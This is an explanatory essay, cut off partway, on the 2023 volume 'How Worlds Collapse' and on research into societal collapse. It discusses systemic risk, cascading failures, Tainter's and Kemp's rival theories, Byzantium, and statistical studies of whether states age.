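# "How Worlds Collapse" (2023), edited by Miguel Centeno and colleagues, and its lessons for technological risk

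## What is "How Worlds Collapse", and what does it mean by collapse?

*How Worlds Collapse* is a collection of twenty essays on why some past societies broke down while others survived, and what their histories can teach people who now depend on worldwide networks of trade, finance and communication. Miguel Centeno, Peter Callahan, Paul Larcey and Thayer Patterson edited it, and Routledge published it in March 2023. The contributors include historians, archaeologists, ecologists, an entomologist and a scholar of nuclear weapons. The editors treat a society as a network of parts that depend on one another, and collapse as the breakup of that network.

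### Where the book came from

All four editors belong to Global Systemic Risk, a research group at Princeton University. Centeno, a sociologist, founded the group and directs it with Larcey, who studied engineering, materials science and finance and also works with the United Kingdom's innovation agency on emerging technologies. Patterson, whose background is in economics, mechanical engineering and finance, coordinates the group. Callahan trained in geography and environmental studies. The editors came to the fall of Rome from the study of globalization, and none of them is a specialist in Rome.

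The group grew out of a two-day conference in September 2012, when the financial crisis was still recent. A few months later, Centeno, Cinlar and colleagues (2013) proposed a standing research community in *Global Systemic Risk*, with that crisis as their leading example. The American housing bubble set it off, they wrote, but the main threat to the world came from the ties among banks and investors rather than from bad loans. Those ties made it almost impossible to estimate the real risk of a deal, and they ruined firms that had behaved well. By its second year, according to Princeton University's *A Risky Proposition* (2014), the community had a core of about two dozen faculty members from fields as far apart as philosophy and engineering.

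"Globalization as Adaptive Complexity", a paper by the four editors, describes how the project began. It appears in *Perspectives on Public Policy in Societal-Environmental Crises*, edited by Izdebski, Haldon and Filipkowski (2022), and is a free-to-read parallel to the editors' own chapter in *How Worlds Collapse*. The editors first set out to learn how globalization works as a system and what risks it carries. They soon decided that they also had to imagine how it might collapse, so they turned to the record of past societies. They held two workshops on collapse and invited biologists, historians, physicists, mathematicians and some writers of dystopian fiction. A university grant supported the wider group of scholars behind the book, the Global Collaborative Network on Historical Systemic Collapse, according to Drumm in *SPIA Researchers Co-Edit Book With Contributions From Global Scholars*.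 Centeno also said that he had always loved post-apocalyptic films and wanted to look at the subject systematically.

### The four parts, and the aim

The book has an introduction and twenty numbered chapters in four parts. (Drumm gives the number of chapters as 25, but the publisher's contents list has twenty.)

The first part of the book is about theory. In the second chapter, after the editors' own, the anthropologist Joseph Tainter surveys some 3,000 years of attempts to explain why societies fall. He sorts the explanations into ten categories and finds that the largest share leave out human choices and assume the society was doing fine until an unexpected disaster struck. He also finds that explanations "wax and wane in popularity according to the issues of the day". That remark seems to apply to this book too, since scholars who had lived through a banking crisis and a pandemic were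 likely to see networks and contagion in the Bronze Age. They may still be right, but this is a reason to check their account against the cases.

Those cases fill the second and longest part, which has eight chapters and 166 pages. Eric Cline writes about the breakdown of the Late Bronze Age kingdoms of the eastern Mediterranean, for which he uses the date 1177 BCE. John Haldon writes about Byzantium between roughly 650 and 800 CE, in a chapter whose title refers to "non-collapse" as well as collapse. Including Byzantium matters for the method because anyone who studies only the societies that fell can't tell whether the survivors had the same weaknesses.

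The third part, on ecology and climate, is the shortest. Lenton, a climate scientist, applies ideas from environmental science to human societies and argues that a turbulent climate helped some complex societies emerge and others collapse. Grozinger and Patch write about honey bees, whose colonies cope well with a sudden shock but can fail under constant stress.

The last part covers future collapse and modelling. In *From Wild West to Mad Max*, Bookstaber uses a single framework of connections forming and failing for both the rise and the fall of a civilization. Anders Sandberg asks whether societies age, as people do, or just run out of luck. This part also includes a chapter on nuclear weapons.

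In Drumm's account, the editors wanted to understand why societies falter or flourish and to get people talking about it, and they offer no roadmap for avoiding collapse. "We are scholars here to point out options," Centeno said. Routledge describes the book more boldly, as offering "early warning signs that can inform decision-making today". One library catalogue still lists it under what looks like a working title, *Historical systemic collapse: managing the end of the world as we know it*, but the word "managing" is not in the published title. It is fairer to judge the editors by the more modest aim. Centeno named several things that failed societies tend to share, including divided elites, high inequality, doubts about legitimacy and overuse of the environment, but he admitted that the project could not explain why some societies with all of these survive.

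### Complex adaptive systems and systemic risk

The editors' argument relies mainly on two technical terms. The first is the complex adaptive system, which has many interacting parts that adjust to one another, so the behavior of the whole can't be explained by any single part.

The editors use food supply as an everyday example in the 2022 paper. Before a loaf reaches a shop, a farmer needs credit, water, fuel, electricity, workers, transport to a mill and a way to communicate with buyers. Each of these is itself a large network, which is why the editors speak of a "system-of-systems". Nobody runs the whole system. A farmer plants more wheat when the price rises, a miller looks for a cheaper supplier, a shipping company changes its route, and each decision alters the conditions under which the others decide. Millions of such adjustments produce results that no one chose. Some are welcome,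 such as the convergence of prices for the same goods across the world, which Centeno and colleagues mention. But effects in such a system can be out of proportion to their causes. They give the example of a blown tire in Detroit, which may lead to cancelled flights in Tokyo.

The second term, systemic risk, is the risk that a disruption spreads through the links of a system and disables much of it. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* (2016), Centeno gave the example of Puerto Rico, which usually has only about two weeks' worth of food on the island. Importing most food is efficient, but if a port closes, the shelves can empty without any farmer or shopkeeper making a mistake. Unlike ordinary risk, systemic risk can't be ruled out by checking that each part is sound.

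The group has tightened its use of the term over the years. In 2013 systemic risk meant the catastrophic threat that individual failures pose to a system through contagion, and Centeno and colleagues thought the financial crisis might be a perfect example of one that had come true. Slides for a colloquium in October 2022, Princeton University's *Global Systemic Risk* (2022), contain a stricter version, in which systemic risk is the risk of a systemic collapse, and a systemic collapse has to pass three tests:

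- An event critically impairs the system's ability to perform its core function.
- The damage shows hysteresis, meaning that the system does not spring back once the pressure on it has gone.
- The main cause is endogenous (inside the system's own structure), even if an exogenous shock, one from outside, set things off.

The April 2010 eruption in Iceland, a favourite example of the group's, shows how the tests apply. Ash stopped flights over much of Europe for about a week. Flower farms in Kenya laid off workers because their crop could not reach European buyers, and Nissan halted production of some models in Japan because it lacked parts. The disruption spread through the system's links, but flights resumed once the danger had passed, so the episode does not meet the hysteresis test for systemic collapse.

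The third test needs care, because if only breakdowns with mainly internal causes count, then "systemic collapses come from within" is true by definition. No historical case could count against it, because a society that an invader or a volcano destroyed outright would be left out of the sample. The 2022 paper's definition of collapse doesn't restrict the causes, so it is much better for testing the editors' claims.

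### What counts as a collapse

The editors use a definition of collapse that comes from the study of networks. A connected society collapses when it breaks up into smaller, less coordinated parts, with lasting harm to the people in it.

The editors' first criterion is that a system breaks up into smaller units, which need less order and organization to keep going. The system must also lose a significant part of what it used to do. A federation that split into provinces but still fed, policed and connected everyone as before would not qualify. The break-up must also do serious long-term harm, which the editors suggest assessing through nutrition, life expectancy or peace. Finally, there must be a clear turning point after which living conditions fall for the people in the system. This criterion distinguishes collapse from the gradual rise and decline of states, which the editors think may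 have quite different causes.

The financial crisis of 2008 was the group's first major example of systemic risk come true, but the editors later class it as a crisis rather than a collapse. Although it was a major shock with heavy costs, the financial system as a whole did not collapse. They do count the years from 1914 to 1945, which they treat as one long war, as a collapse because the war brought down the global social and political order. Few people would dispute either classification, but the editors don't say how much function a system must lose before a crisis becomes a collapse, so readers have to use their own judgement for anything between these two cases.

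Collapses also differ in reach, and in the editors' view they often bring down a larger framework of organization rather than a whole civilization. The western Roman Empire broke into much smaller political units that had far less to do with one another, while the eastern half kept its structure and something of its identity for another thousand years. The editors read the end of the classic Maya period in the same way, with the city-states breaking up into smaller farming communities while Maya civilization went on.

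Rome also casts doubt on the idea of a clear turning point. Haldon told Drumm that the empire's collapse took 250 years, or seven to eight generations, and that historians tend "to push lots of years into very small sentences". Most people alive then would not have known that they were living through a collapse. Centeno agrees that everything need not fall at once, and describes gaps that open between some parts while other links hold. A turning point may be compatible with such a slow collapse if it marks only the start, but historians would then be choosing the date afterwards, and they may well choose different ones. Haldon, Chase and colleagues (2020) stress in *Demystifying Collapse*, a paper to which the editors refer their readers, that societies function at many levels and at different paces, which is one reason a single date is hard to defend.

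### A long dispute over the word

The editors acknowledge that scholars have never agreed on what "collapse" means. The usual starting point is Tainter's definition, which Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, gives as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. Complexity here includes specialized work, social ranks and central control. Luke Kemp, who wrote the third chapter of *How Worlds Collapse*, uses a stricter definition in *A People's History of Collapse*, the introduction to his later book *Goliath's Curse*. The failure of a government, the breakdown of an economy and the death of a large number of people each have their own name, and Kemp speaks of societal collapse only when all of a society's systems of power crumble together, fairly quickly and for a long time. Middleton, in *Understanding Collapse*, doubts the stories about collapse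 more than the definitions. He thinks popular myths about Rome, the Maya and Easter Island have hidden how resilient ordinary communities were.

The disagreement over wording reflects a real disagreement about whether collapse is bad. In *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?*, Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo point out that if collapse means a loss of hierarchy and central control, the breakup of the European colonial empires in the mid-twentieth century counts as one, though most people would celebrate it. They propose that a society collapses when it loses the collective capacity to meet most of its people's basic needs, such as water, food and security, and cannot easily get it back. They note that scholars on both sides of the Maya debate accept that the divine kings lost their power. By the proposed definition, whether Maya society collapsed depends on why its population shrank.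 It collapsed if people starved or died in wars, but adapted if they left for better land.

The editors' definition falls between Tainter's and that of Steel and colleagues, because it requires both fragmentation and harm. They also cite the end of the colonial empires, which some parts of the world might lament and others celebrate, and add that the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs made room for mammals. They write that one person's collapse may be another's opportunity, and conclude that scholars should set value judgements aside and describe collapse as an ecologist would, as niches that vanish and niches that open. This is hard to reconcile with their own definition, which counts a break-up as a collapse only if living conditions fall. When an empire ends, conditions may fall in the capital and rise in the provinces, so somebody has to decide whose conditions to measure. Steel and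 colleagues choose the majority's, which makes their definition clearer on this point.

The choice changes how we judge actual cases. *The people's history of collapse*, a review of Kemp's book on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes Kemp's evidence that most people were better off after the Bronze Age collapses, growing taller and healthier once their rulers stopped taking so much from them. After Rome fell, a vast part of the population fared badly because whole regions had specialized in goods to sell across a large connected market. When that market vanished, they had to work out again what to produce and how.

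## How can connection and complexity bring a society down?

The Roman regions that specialized for a distant market had good reason to, because a province that grows olives and buys its grain usually ends up with more of both than one that tries to grow everything. The editors start from this gain and argue that the links that make a society rich also make it fragile.

Connection brings wealth by letting people specialize and trade. Competition then rewards whoever uses the links most cheaply, and among the easiest costs to cut is slack, the spare capacity, reserves and backups that look wasteful until something fails. A factory that gets its parts on the morning it needs them doesn't have to pay for a warehouse. But when floods closed hard-drive plants in Thailand in 2011, computer makers on other continents soon ran short of drives.

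With little slack left, the links become tightly coupled, so a failure in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. In a talk in Poland, the group at Princeton University (2022) accepted that worldwide connections are old, but thought the degree of interdependence and the speed and scale of the traffic were new.

Finally, nobody is responsible for the whole system. A warehouse costs one firm money but also protects many others that it will never deal with, so even a well-informed firm will probably build one that is too small.

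In *Globalization and Fragility*, Centeno, Callahan and colleagues apply this reasoning to past societies, where farming, water, transport and finance each added "a layer of complexity and fragility". The argument that efficiency removes slack seems weaker for these societies, because many ancient states stored grain against bad harvests and few faced a competitor who would undercut them for doing so.

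### Why the editors look inside first

The editors accept that droughts and invasions do great harm, but they rank internal causes higher because similar shocks can hit two societies and bring down only one. The difference must then come from the societies themselves.

Roman makes the same comparison within a single society over time. The Minoans had survived earlier earthquakes, and Rome had fought off earlier attacks on its frontier. Anyone who blames the last earthquake or invasion still has to explain why the earlier ones did not have the same effect. In *How Scholars Explain Collapse*, Tainter likewise urges scholars to look for how each civilization contributed to its own fall.

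Comparing a society that survived a shock with one that collapsed shows which was sturdier only if the shocks were alike. Florian Jehn, in Existential Crunch's *Mapping out collapse research*, pictures a society's resilience as a line that rises and falls over time as shocks of different sizes hit the society. It collapses when a shock is larger than its resilience at that moment. A fragile society can therefore last a long time if it is lucky enough to avoid large shocks, while an enormous shock can bring down a sturdy one. To show that the survivor was sturdier, a historian needs to measure the shocks independently of the damage they did.

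The editors use "managerial failure" to mean that the people in charge don't see a growing problem, or see it and fail to adapt. This fits a little awkwardly with the claim that nobody runs the whole, because it is hard to say which manager failed. Perhaps each one did a reasonable job and the trouble lay in the links between their jobs. Roman raises another difficulty, that elites mismanage things in every period. Bad management shortly before a collapse therefore proves little, and saying that a society failed to adapt doesn't explain what stopped it.

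### Six ways a failure can grow

The editors list six mechanisms that can turn a small disturbance into a large one. One is the tipping point, a threshold past which a small push moves a system into a different state, a change that is hard to reverse. A shallow lake can take in fertilizer from nearby fields for years and stay clear, then turn green with algae within a few seasons. Cutting fertilizer back to last year's level won't clear it, because the mud now releases nutrients it had stored.

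Feedback loops often cause such thresholds. In these loops, the effects of a change strengthen or weaken that change. Some loops are stabilizing. In Thomas Malthus's argument, as Roman describes it, a growing population eats more food, and the resulting shortage holds the population down. Other loops are self-reinforcing. In a bank run, each withdrawal gives the remaining customers more reason to withdraw.

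Trouble can spread through a connected system by contagion or by cascade. In contagion, it passes by contact, as the Black Death passed from port to port along trade routes. In a cascade, each failure overloads another part, which may be far away. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues explain how this happens in a power grid in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (2017). When a line fails, its current shifts to all the parallel paths at once, and the weakest of them may be hundreds of miles away. Many successive outages in the 1996 blackout in the western United States were that far apart. Quarantine can stop contagion, but a grid operator who cuts off the lines around a failed one may only push more current onto the rest.

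In a synchronous failure, several systems fail at about the same time, and each failure uses up help needed for the others. In 2008, food and oil prices peaked only months before the banking crisis did, so poor countries that had just paid high prices for imports then found it harder to borrow and export.

The editors' last mechanism, the cycle, is much slower. Peter Turchin, who wrote the final chapter of *How Worlds Collapse*, is known for a theory of "secular cycles" that Jehn summarizes in Existential Crunch. In this theory, a population with room to grow prospers and cooperates. Once the room runs out, wages fall and too many members of the elite compete for too few high positions. Trust declines until something like a civil war reduces the population, and growth can start again. Critics find the theory too simple and too reliant on what is easy to measure.

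A historian with six mechanisms to choose from can find at least one in almost any collapse. The list is more useful when it leads to a claim that evidence could contradict, such as that cities failed in the order they depended on one another.

### Normal accidents

In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow explained in detail how such failures start. A normal accident is a disaster that arises from unforeseen interactions in a complex, tightly coupled system. Such accidents may be rare, but Perrow called them normal because the system's design makes one likely sooner or later, even if everybody does a decent job.

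His leading case was the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where small faults combined in a way nobody had foreseen. A fault in minor plumbing stopped the pumps that sent water to the steam generators. Backup pumps started, but workers had left the valves on their lines closed after maintenance. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut. Cooling water escaped through the open valve. Misleading instrument readings made the operators think the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

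Perrow thought that systems were most dangerous when they were both complex and tightly coupled. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers can mostly foresee how its parts will affect one another. The parts of a university often interact in unexpected ways, but there is usually time to sort out the problems. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and the two problems call for opposite remedies. Tight coupling calls for drilled staff who follow central orders at once, while complexity calls for people on the spot who are free to improvise. Adding safety devices may not help either, since each one, like the relief valve, is another part that can interact with the rest.

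Most societies have much more slack than a reactor. If a road closes, people can take another route or eat something else, and they often have months to adjust. So Perrow's idea fits an electricity grid or a payment system better than it fits a farming empire that took 250 years to collapse.

### An illustration with ten suppliers

A small difference in spare capacity can determine whether one failure is a nuisance or a disaster. Suppose ten linked suppliers must together always carry 1,000 units, with each carrying 100. If one fails, the other nine share its load equally, so each must carry about 111 units.

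Suppose first that each supplier can carry at most 110, 10% more than its normal load. If one fails, the other nine must carry 1,000 ÷ 9, or about 111 each. That is just over their limit, so they all fail too.

With a limit of 120, they survive that failure. But if two fail at once, the remaining eight must carry 1,000 ÷ 8, or 125 each, and again everything fails. The extra slack means that it takes two simultaneous failures, rather than one, to bring down the system. An inspector who checked the suppliers one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them, and after years of single failures without harm, everyone could come to believe the system was safe.

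### Costly complexity or greedy elites?

Two contributors to the book are known for rival accounts of what weakens a society from within. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), Tainter argues that societies weaken because solving problems takes up their resources. A society responds to each new problem by adding something, such as officials, canals or soldiers, which it then has to maintain. Jehn's example in Existential Crunch is sewage, since a city has to keep monitoring, repairing and extending the system. Societies also use the most accessible energy first, so later supplies take more energy to obtain.

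Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* describes the theory that collapse is a response to "declining marginal returns on investment in complexity". The marginal return is what the latest addition brings in. Imagine that every canal takes 10 sacks of grain a year to maintain. The first waters the best land and yields 50 extra sacks, the fifth yields 12 and the sixth only 8. The network as a whole still yields more grain than it uses, so the society looks prosperous, but building another canal is no longer a good way to respond to a bad year. If upkeep keeps rising, a simpler way of life may start to look better.

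Kemp's chapter has the title "Diminishing Returns on Extraction", which shifts attention to who takes the returns. He explained his thinking at length on the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), in an interview about his later book. By extraction he means that elites take more and more energy, labor and value from the people below them, and from the environment too. In his view this becomes possible where three conditions meet:

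- People depend on resources that others can easily see, steal and store.
- A small group can monopolize the best weapons.
- The land is hard to leave.

Kemp contrasts Egypt with Papua New Guinea, which took up farming at about the same time. Egyptian rulers could seize and store grain. Papua New Guinea's bananas, yams and taro were much harder to hoard, and no state arose there.

After that, power tends to bring more power. Kemp cites the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that wealth tends to grow faster than wages, and adds that the rich can buy lobbyists, loyal clients, media outlets or even private armies. He says many early settlements began fairly equal and became unstable once inequality was high. In a review of the later book, *Goliath's Curse*, Ikenberry (2026) also lists territorial overreach, corruption, environmental damage and poor leadership among Kemp's causes.

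Tainter, Kemp and the editors all think that weakness builds up inside a society, often because of what made it successful, and that an outside shock may then make it collapse. A society can therefore look strongest when it is already in trouble. In *Humanity’s Endgame*, a profile of Kemp, Wismayer similarly writes that autocracy and social complexity project strength and hide weaknesses.

These accounts are hard to test against each other because connection, complexity and inequality tend to rise together, but the accounts do lead to different predictions. In selections reprinted by the Schumacher Center for a New Economics, Tainter writes that we have to ask what a population gains from complexity, whether we think society rests on conflict or on cooperation. His theory can therefore work without greedy elites. If Kemp is right, the more unequal of two equally complex societies should usually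 fall sooner. If Tainter is right, inequality should matter much less once we allow for the burdens and benefits of complexity. If the editors are right, the pattern of links should itself matter, and even a fair and well-run city may fall when its trading partners do.

Complex societies with little inequality would be the most informative cases. On the podcast The Great Simplification, Kemp gave two examples: the Indus Valley cities, the largest of which had perhaps 40,000 people, and Teotihuacan in Mexico after what looks like a revolt. Archaeologists have found no clear sign of rulers in either. Yet the Indus cities declined from about 1900 BCE, so societies can collapse without steep inequality.

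Roman's objection to stories of class conflict also applies here, since some class conflict is always present. Kemp can reply that he means rising inequality. That is a better claim, but testing it requires measurements over time, such as house sizes, from societies that survived as well as those that fell.

### When links make a system safer

Connection can also make a system less fragile, because links carry help as well as failures. Suppose the ten suppliers from the earlier example have a limit of 120, and each has a 1% chance of failing in any month, independently of the others. Without links, customers lose 100 units for every failure, an average of 10 units a month. With links, they lose nothing when one supplier fails, but all 1,000 units when two or more fail in the same month. The chance of that is about 0.43%, so the average loss is 4.3 units a month. The links more than halve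 the average loss, but they also cause a total failure about once in twenty years.

The answer changes if each supplier's chance of failing rises to 5%, because the average loss is then 50 units without links and about 86 with them.

Korkali and colleagues, whom the editors cite, studied the question with a much more realistic model. They simulated the Polish power grid, with 2,383 nodes, and a communication network that could help operators control it. They varied the share of grid nodes linked to the communication network, knocked out 5% of the grid nodes at random, and counted how often the grid could still meet at least half of demand. They ran 1,000 random disturbances for each estimate.

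In a simple model in which failures passed directly between the two networks, more links made the system more fragile. The result reversed when the researchers included the links' role in controlling the grid. Every simulated minute, a control center collected measurements from the nodes it could reach and calculated the smallest cuts in supply and demand that would relieve the overloaded lines. Adding links let the center monitor and adjust more of the grid, which became steadily more robust.

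This held when the communication network had perfect backup power. It also held in a middle case that the researchers considered plausible, where a communication node became more likely to fail as the power loss around it grew. But more links did more harm than good in their most pessimistic version, where a power failure always knocked out the local communication node, and losing that node immediately shut down the generators there and cut off the customers.

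So interdependence reduced cascades only when the link did something useful during the emergency and failures could not easily cross it. Batteries at the communication nodes help keep failures from crossing. These are simulations, and the researchers say that any real pair of networks will behave differently. Still, they are enough to refute the general claim that more connection means more fragility. The editors' argument still holds in a narrower form, for links that carry overloads faster than they carry help.

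### Resisting a shock or recovering from it

The editors recommend balancing resistance to shocks with recovery from them, since money and effort spent on one are not available for the other. The ten suppliers could resist better by each raising their limit from 110 to 130. This would take 200 more units of capacity in total, idle on most days, and would let the system survive two failures at once. A third would put 143 units on each of the remaining seven, and they would all fail.

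They could instead keep the limit of 110 and let each supplier refuse any load above it. After one failure, nine suppliers would deliver 990 of the 1,000 units, and after two, eight would deliver 880. Customers would lose some supply with each failure, but most of the system would still be running and could help restart the rest. However, someone would have to decide which customers go without, which is difficult when nobody runs the system.

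Protection can also create new weaknesses. In their chapter of the book, *Conservation of fragility and the collapse of social orders*, Anderies and Levin (2023) argue that the feedbacks that regulate a society can become so tangled that they hide its fragilities, and that robustness in one respect tends to come with fragility in another. A levee, for example, keeps out ordinary floods, so more people build behind it, and the rare flood that comes over the top reaches many more houses.

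## Does history bear the argument out, and can collapse be foreseen?

The editors rank internal weakness above outside shocks as a cause of collapse, so the most useful cases are societies that survived an enormous shock. One such case in the book is Byzantium, the eastern half of the Roman Empire.

### How Byzantium held

In the mid-sixth century, Byzantium was the largest state in western Eurasia. Islamic armies later conquered its eastern provinces, and by 700 it had lost three-quarters of its territory. According to *Byzantium* (2020), no other territorial empire has lost so much land and kept its political identity for another seven centuries.

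Haldon's chapter, *Collapse and Non-Collapse*, covers both the losses and the survival, and his book *The empire that would not die* (2016) explains the survival at length. The rugged land that remained in Anatolia and around the Aegean helped, because enemies could not occupy the towns permanently and were exposed to counterattack, according to the publisher's summary at Bookpath. The state also kept collecting taxes, as Open Letters Monthly's *Book Review* mentions, and its officials could still arrest dissident clergy in distant provinces. Haldon also argues that most subjects accepted a religious view of the world with Constantinople at its center, according to the review in Bryn Mawr Classical Review (2016).

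Byzantium still had some of the weaknesses that Centeno found common among failed societies. By 713, after a series of violent coups, the deacon Agathon was writing with contempt about the incompetence of the imperial office. Perhaps it helped Byzantium survive that the plotters agreed someone should rule from Constantinople and fought only over who. Centeno told Drumm that a society is much more likely to survive "if people do not question basic mutual understandings", and Byzantium seems to fit. We know Byzantium survived, though, and to predict survival from shared beliefs, a historian would have to measure them without knowing which societies survived.

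The same armies destroyed the region's other great power, Sasanian Persia, in about twenty years. Comparing how the two empires fared under the same shock seems useful for the editors' argument, but geography may explain part of the difference, so Byzantine institutions may not deserve all the credit. The Persian capital lay on the open plains of Iraq and fell early, while the sea, strong walls and the mountains of Anatolia protected Constantinople.

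### The Pueblo, the Bronze Age and a young Polish state

Timothy Kohler, an archaeologist at Washington State University, wrote with colleagues about the Pueblo societies of the American Southwest. These maize farmers went through several cycles of growth and contraction, which ended in crises around 700, 890, 1145 and 1285. Each time, population, maize growing and town life declined while violence rose. *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), Bangladesh Post's reprint of a BBC article by Luke Kemp and co-authors, reports that the Pueblo population recovered more slowly from shocks such as droughts just before its collapses. In Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, Kohler says that droughts and catastrophes are often "just triggers", and that a society's internal dynamics determine whether they lead to collapse.

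This evidence supports the editors' argument better than the Byzantine case does, because it compares the same people at different times. But it doesn't identify the weakness, and a run of worse droughts would also slow recovery.

*How Worlds Collapse* is mostly about weaknesses that build up, but *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* found that downturns made the surviving populations more resilient. The paper speculates that hard times taught people more about their land and strengthened ties between neighboring communities.

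If the Late Bronze Age kingdoms fell in a cascade, each should have fallen after the ones it depended on, whereas one long drought across the region could have ruined them in any order. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) treats 1177 BCE as a rough date for a process that took decades. Unless archaeologists can date the destruction of each city more closely than that, the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

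A case from outside the book also counts against a simple rule that links are dangerous. *Unbalanced social–ecological acceleration led to state formation failure in early medieval Poland* describes a state that grew very fast in the tenth century and then collapsed. To stabilize it, the elite had to create or join several political, economic and cultural networks at once, but they failed, which left the state with too few links.

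### Sandberg's case that societies do not age

Three or four cases are too few to show whether fragility normally builds up, but hundreds of lifespans might be enough. *What are patterns of rise and decline?* traces the comparison of civilizations to aging bodies back to Herodotus, before 400 BC. In his chapter, Anders Sandberg asks whether the comparison is true. He notes in the abstract of a talk at INET Oxford that the usual explanations of collapse imply a risk that grows over time, whether the proposed cause is environmental damage, complexity or moral decay.

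If so, old societies should fall at a higher rate than young ones. In 2011 the scientist Samuel Arbesman tested this on 41 empires that existed between 3000 BCE and 600 CE and found no such effect. The empires' lifespans followed an exponential curve with an average of about 220 years. Sivadas reports in *Statistical Nature of Civilizational Threats* that Sandberg got the same result from other datasets and concluded that civilizations do not age.

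An exponential curve means a constant hazard rate, which is the chance that a state that has survived so far ends in the next year. If λ is the hazard rate, the share of states still standing after t years is

S(t) = exp(−λt)

In *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, Harper fitted such a curve to 87 civilizations, using dates Kemp had collected, and got a rate of 0.35% a year (λ = 0.0035). At that rate, exp(−0.35), or about 70%, would remain after a century. Half would be gone when exp(−λt) = 1/2, which gives t = 0.693 ÷ 0.0035, or about 198 years, and a quarter would remain after another 198 years.

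The chance that a state already t years old lasts another s years is S(t + s) ÷ S(t), which equals exp(−λs) and so does not depend on the state's age. A state that has stood for 500 years has the same 50% chance of lasting another 198 years as a new state.

Harper gives a half-life of 82 years, but that would need a rate of about 0.85%. In a second paper, *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences*, he uses the same 87 lifespans to argue that civilizations do age, with a half-life of about 840 years. That can't be right either, because he also reports that only a small group lasted longer than 577 years. The two papers are therefore weak evidence for or against aging.

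Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, ran a much stronger test, using 168 empires with an average lifespan of 298 years. An exponential curve with that average has a median of about 207 years and a standard deviation of 298. The actual figures were 210 and 310. A formal test found no significant difference between the data and the curve, though Ciliberti points out that this doesn't prove the curve correct. The standard form of that test is also less likely to detect a difference when the curve's average is calculated from the same data, as it was here.

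A society's structure can matter even if its hazard rate is constant. A fragile state could face a higher risk than a sturdy one, with both risks staying steady over time. The usual explanation for steady risk is the "Red Queen" effect, named after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place. A state may get better at surviving, but its rivals get better too. According to Harper's summary of Sandberg's chapter, a society also changes its surroundings in ways that can create new threats, so its risk may rise over time even though it has lost none of its abilities.

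### The case that they do

Eight months after *How Worlds Collapse* came out, three of its contributors, Kemp, Kohler and Lenton, co-wrote a paper with the opposite result. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply over about its first two centuries and then leveled off.

They took 324 states between 2000 BC and AD 1800 from MOROS, Kemp's collection of state lifespans, and 291 polities from Seshat, a databank that historians and archaeologists maintain. They then used survival analysis, a method from medicine and engineering, to calculate what share of the states that reached each age ended soon afterwards. If states don't age, that share should be the same at year 1 and year 100, but in both databases it rose with age. Historians often disagree about when a state began or ended, so the team tried both early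 and late dates. They also left out dynasties, which tend to be short-lived because of succession disputes, and the pattern remained.

The resemblance to human aging is only partial. A person's risk of dying doubles about every six or seven years, so almost nobody lives much past 100. The risk for states stops rising, so a few last for a very long time. New states "appear to have some benefit of youth", according to a passage from the paper quoted in Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024). Washington State University reports that the pattern was similar in Europe, the early Americas and China.

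Scheffer and colleagues suggest environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and extractive institutions as possible causes. These include both Tainter's and Kemp's explanations, and the lifespans alone are not enough to choose between them.

### Why the studies disagree

Sample size probably explains much of the conflict with Arbesman. Suppose the true risk starts at 0.1% a year, climbs steadily to 0.5% at year 200 and stays there. About 55% of states would reach their 200th year, as they would under a constant risk of 0.3%, and the two patterns would differ mainly among young states. By year 50, the rising risk would have ended 3 of Arbesman's 41 empires and the constant risk about 6. A gap that small could easily be lost in random variation. Among 324 states, the figures would be 23 and 45, a difference that is much easier to detect.

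With Ciliberti's 168 empires the gap would be 12 against 23, so size is a less convincing explanation there. Definitions may matter more. Ciliberti counts the Roman and Byzantine empires as one long-lived empire but every Chinese dynasty as a separate one. Kemp's dataset treats even Rome's change from republic to empire as an end. Lenton, in a University of Exeter release, takes some hope from societies that came through crises and lasted much longer, but only by reinventing themselves. Whoever compiles the list decides whether such a society counts as one old state or two younger ones, and splitting long-lived states into shorter-lived ones makes middle age look more dangerous.

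The choice of states could also produce some apparent aging. MOROS includes only states whose institutions could function without relying on the ruler's charisma. This rule is sensible, but it excludes conquerors' realms that fell apart when the founder died, and so misses many early collapses. Small states that lasted ten years also left fewer records than ones that lasted two hundred. Both gaps would make young states look safer than they were. But they should mostly affect the first few decades, so they don't easily explain a risk that keeps rising until year 200.

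An opposite statistical effect can hide aging. If some states are frail from the start, they tend to fall first, so the states that survive longer are sturdier. Each state could then grow weaker every year while the average risk stayed flat. So Sandberg's constant rate doesn't rule out aging in individual states, and the plateau Scheffer and colleagues found doesn't prove that aging stops at 200 years.

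*Cliophysics*, a study of political stability in modern Africa, looked at governments rather than states and found U-shaped failure rates in many countries, with risk high for new governments, then lower, then rising again. The high early risk fits poorly with any "benefit of youth", but a change of government is a much smaller event than the end of a state.

On balance, the evidence for some early aging looks a little stronger, because it comes from two larger datasets and a method designed for the question. But it is evidence about states, while the editors' argument is about collapse. An end date in MOROS may mark a coup that most farmers barely noticed or a collapse like that of Mycenaean Greece, which lost its government, its writing and much of its population. Kemp wants to separate the two in future versions. For now, he has also left out 30 polities because their dates or status as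 states were too uncertain. These include the Maya, the Indus Valley civilization and Rapa Nui (Easter Island), which are among the most famous cases in the debate.

### How a warning sign would work

A state's recent behavior might be a better guide than its age to when it will fall. George Hagstrom and Simon Levin take up this possibility in their chapter. Their 2021 preprint on the subject, *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions*, starts with a ball in a landscape of two valleys separated by a ridge. The ball represents the system's condition, and small random knocks keep it moving. As long as its valley is deep, the ball rolls back to the bottom after each knock.

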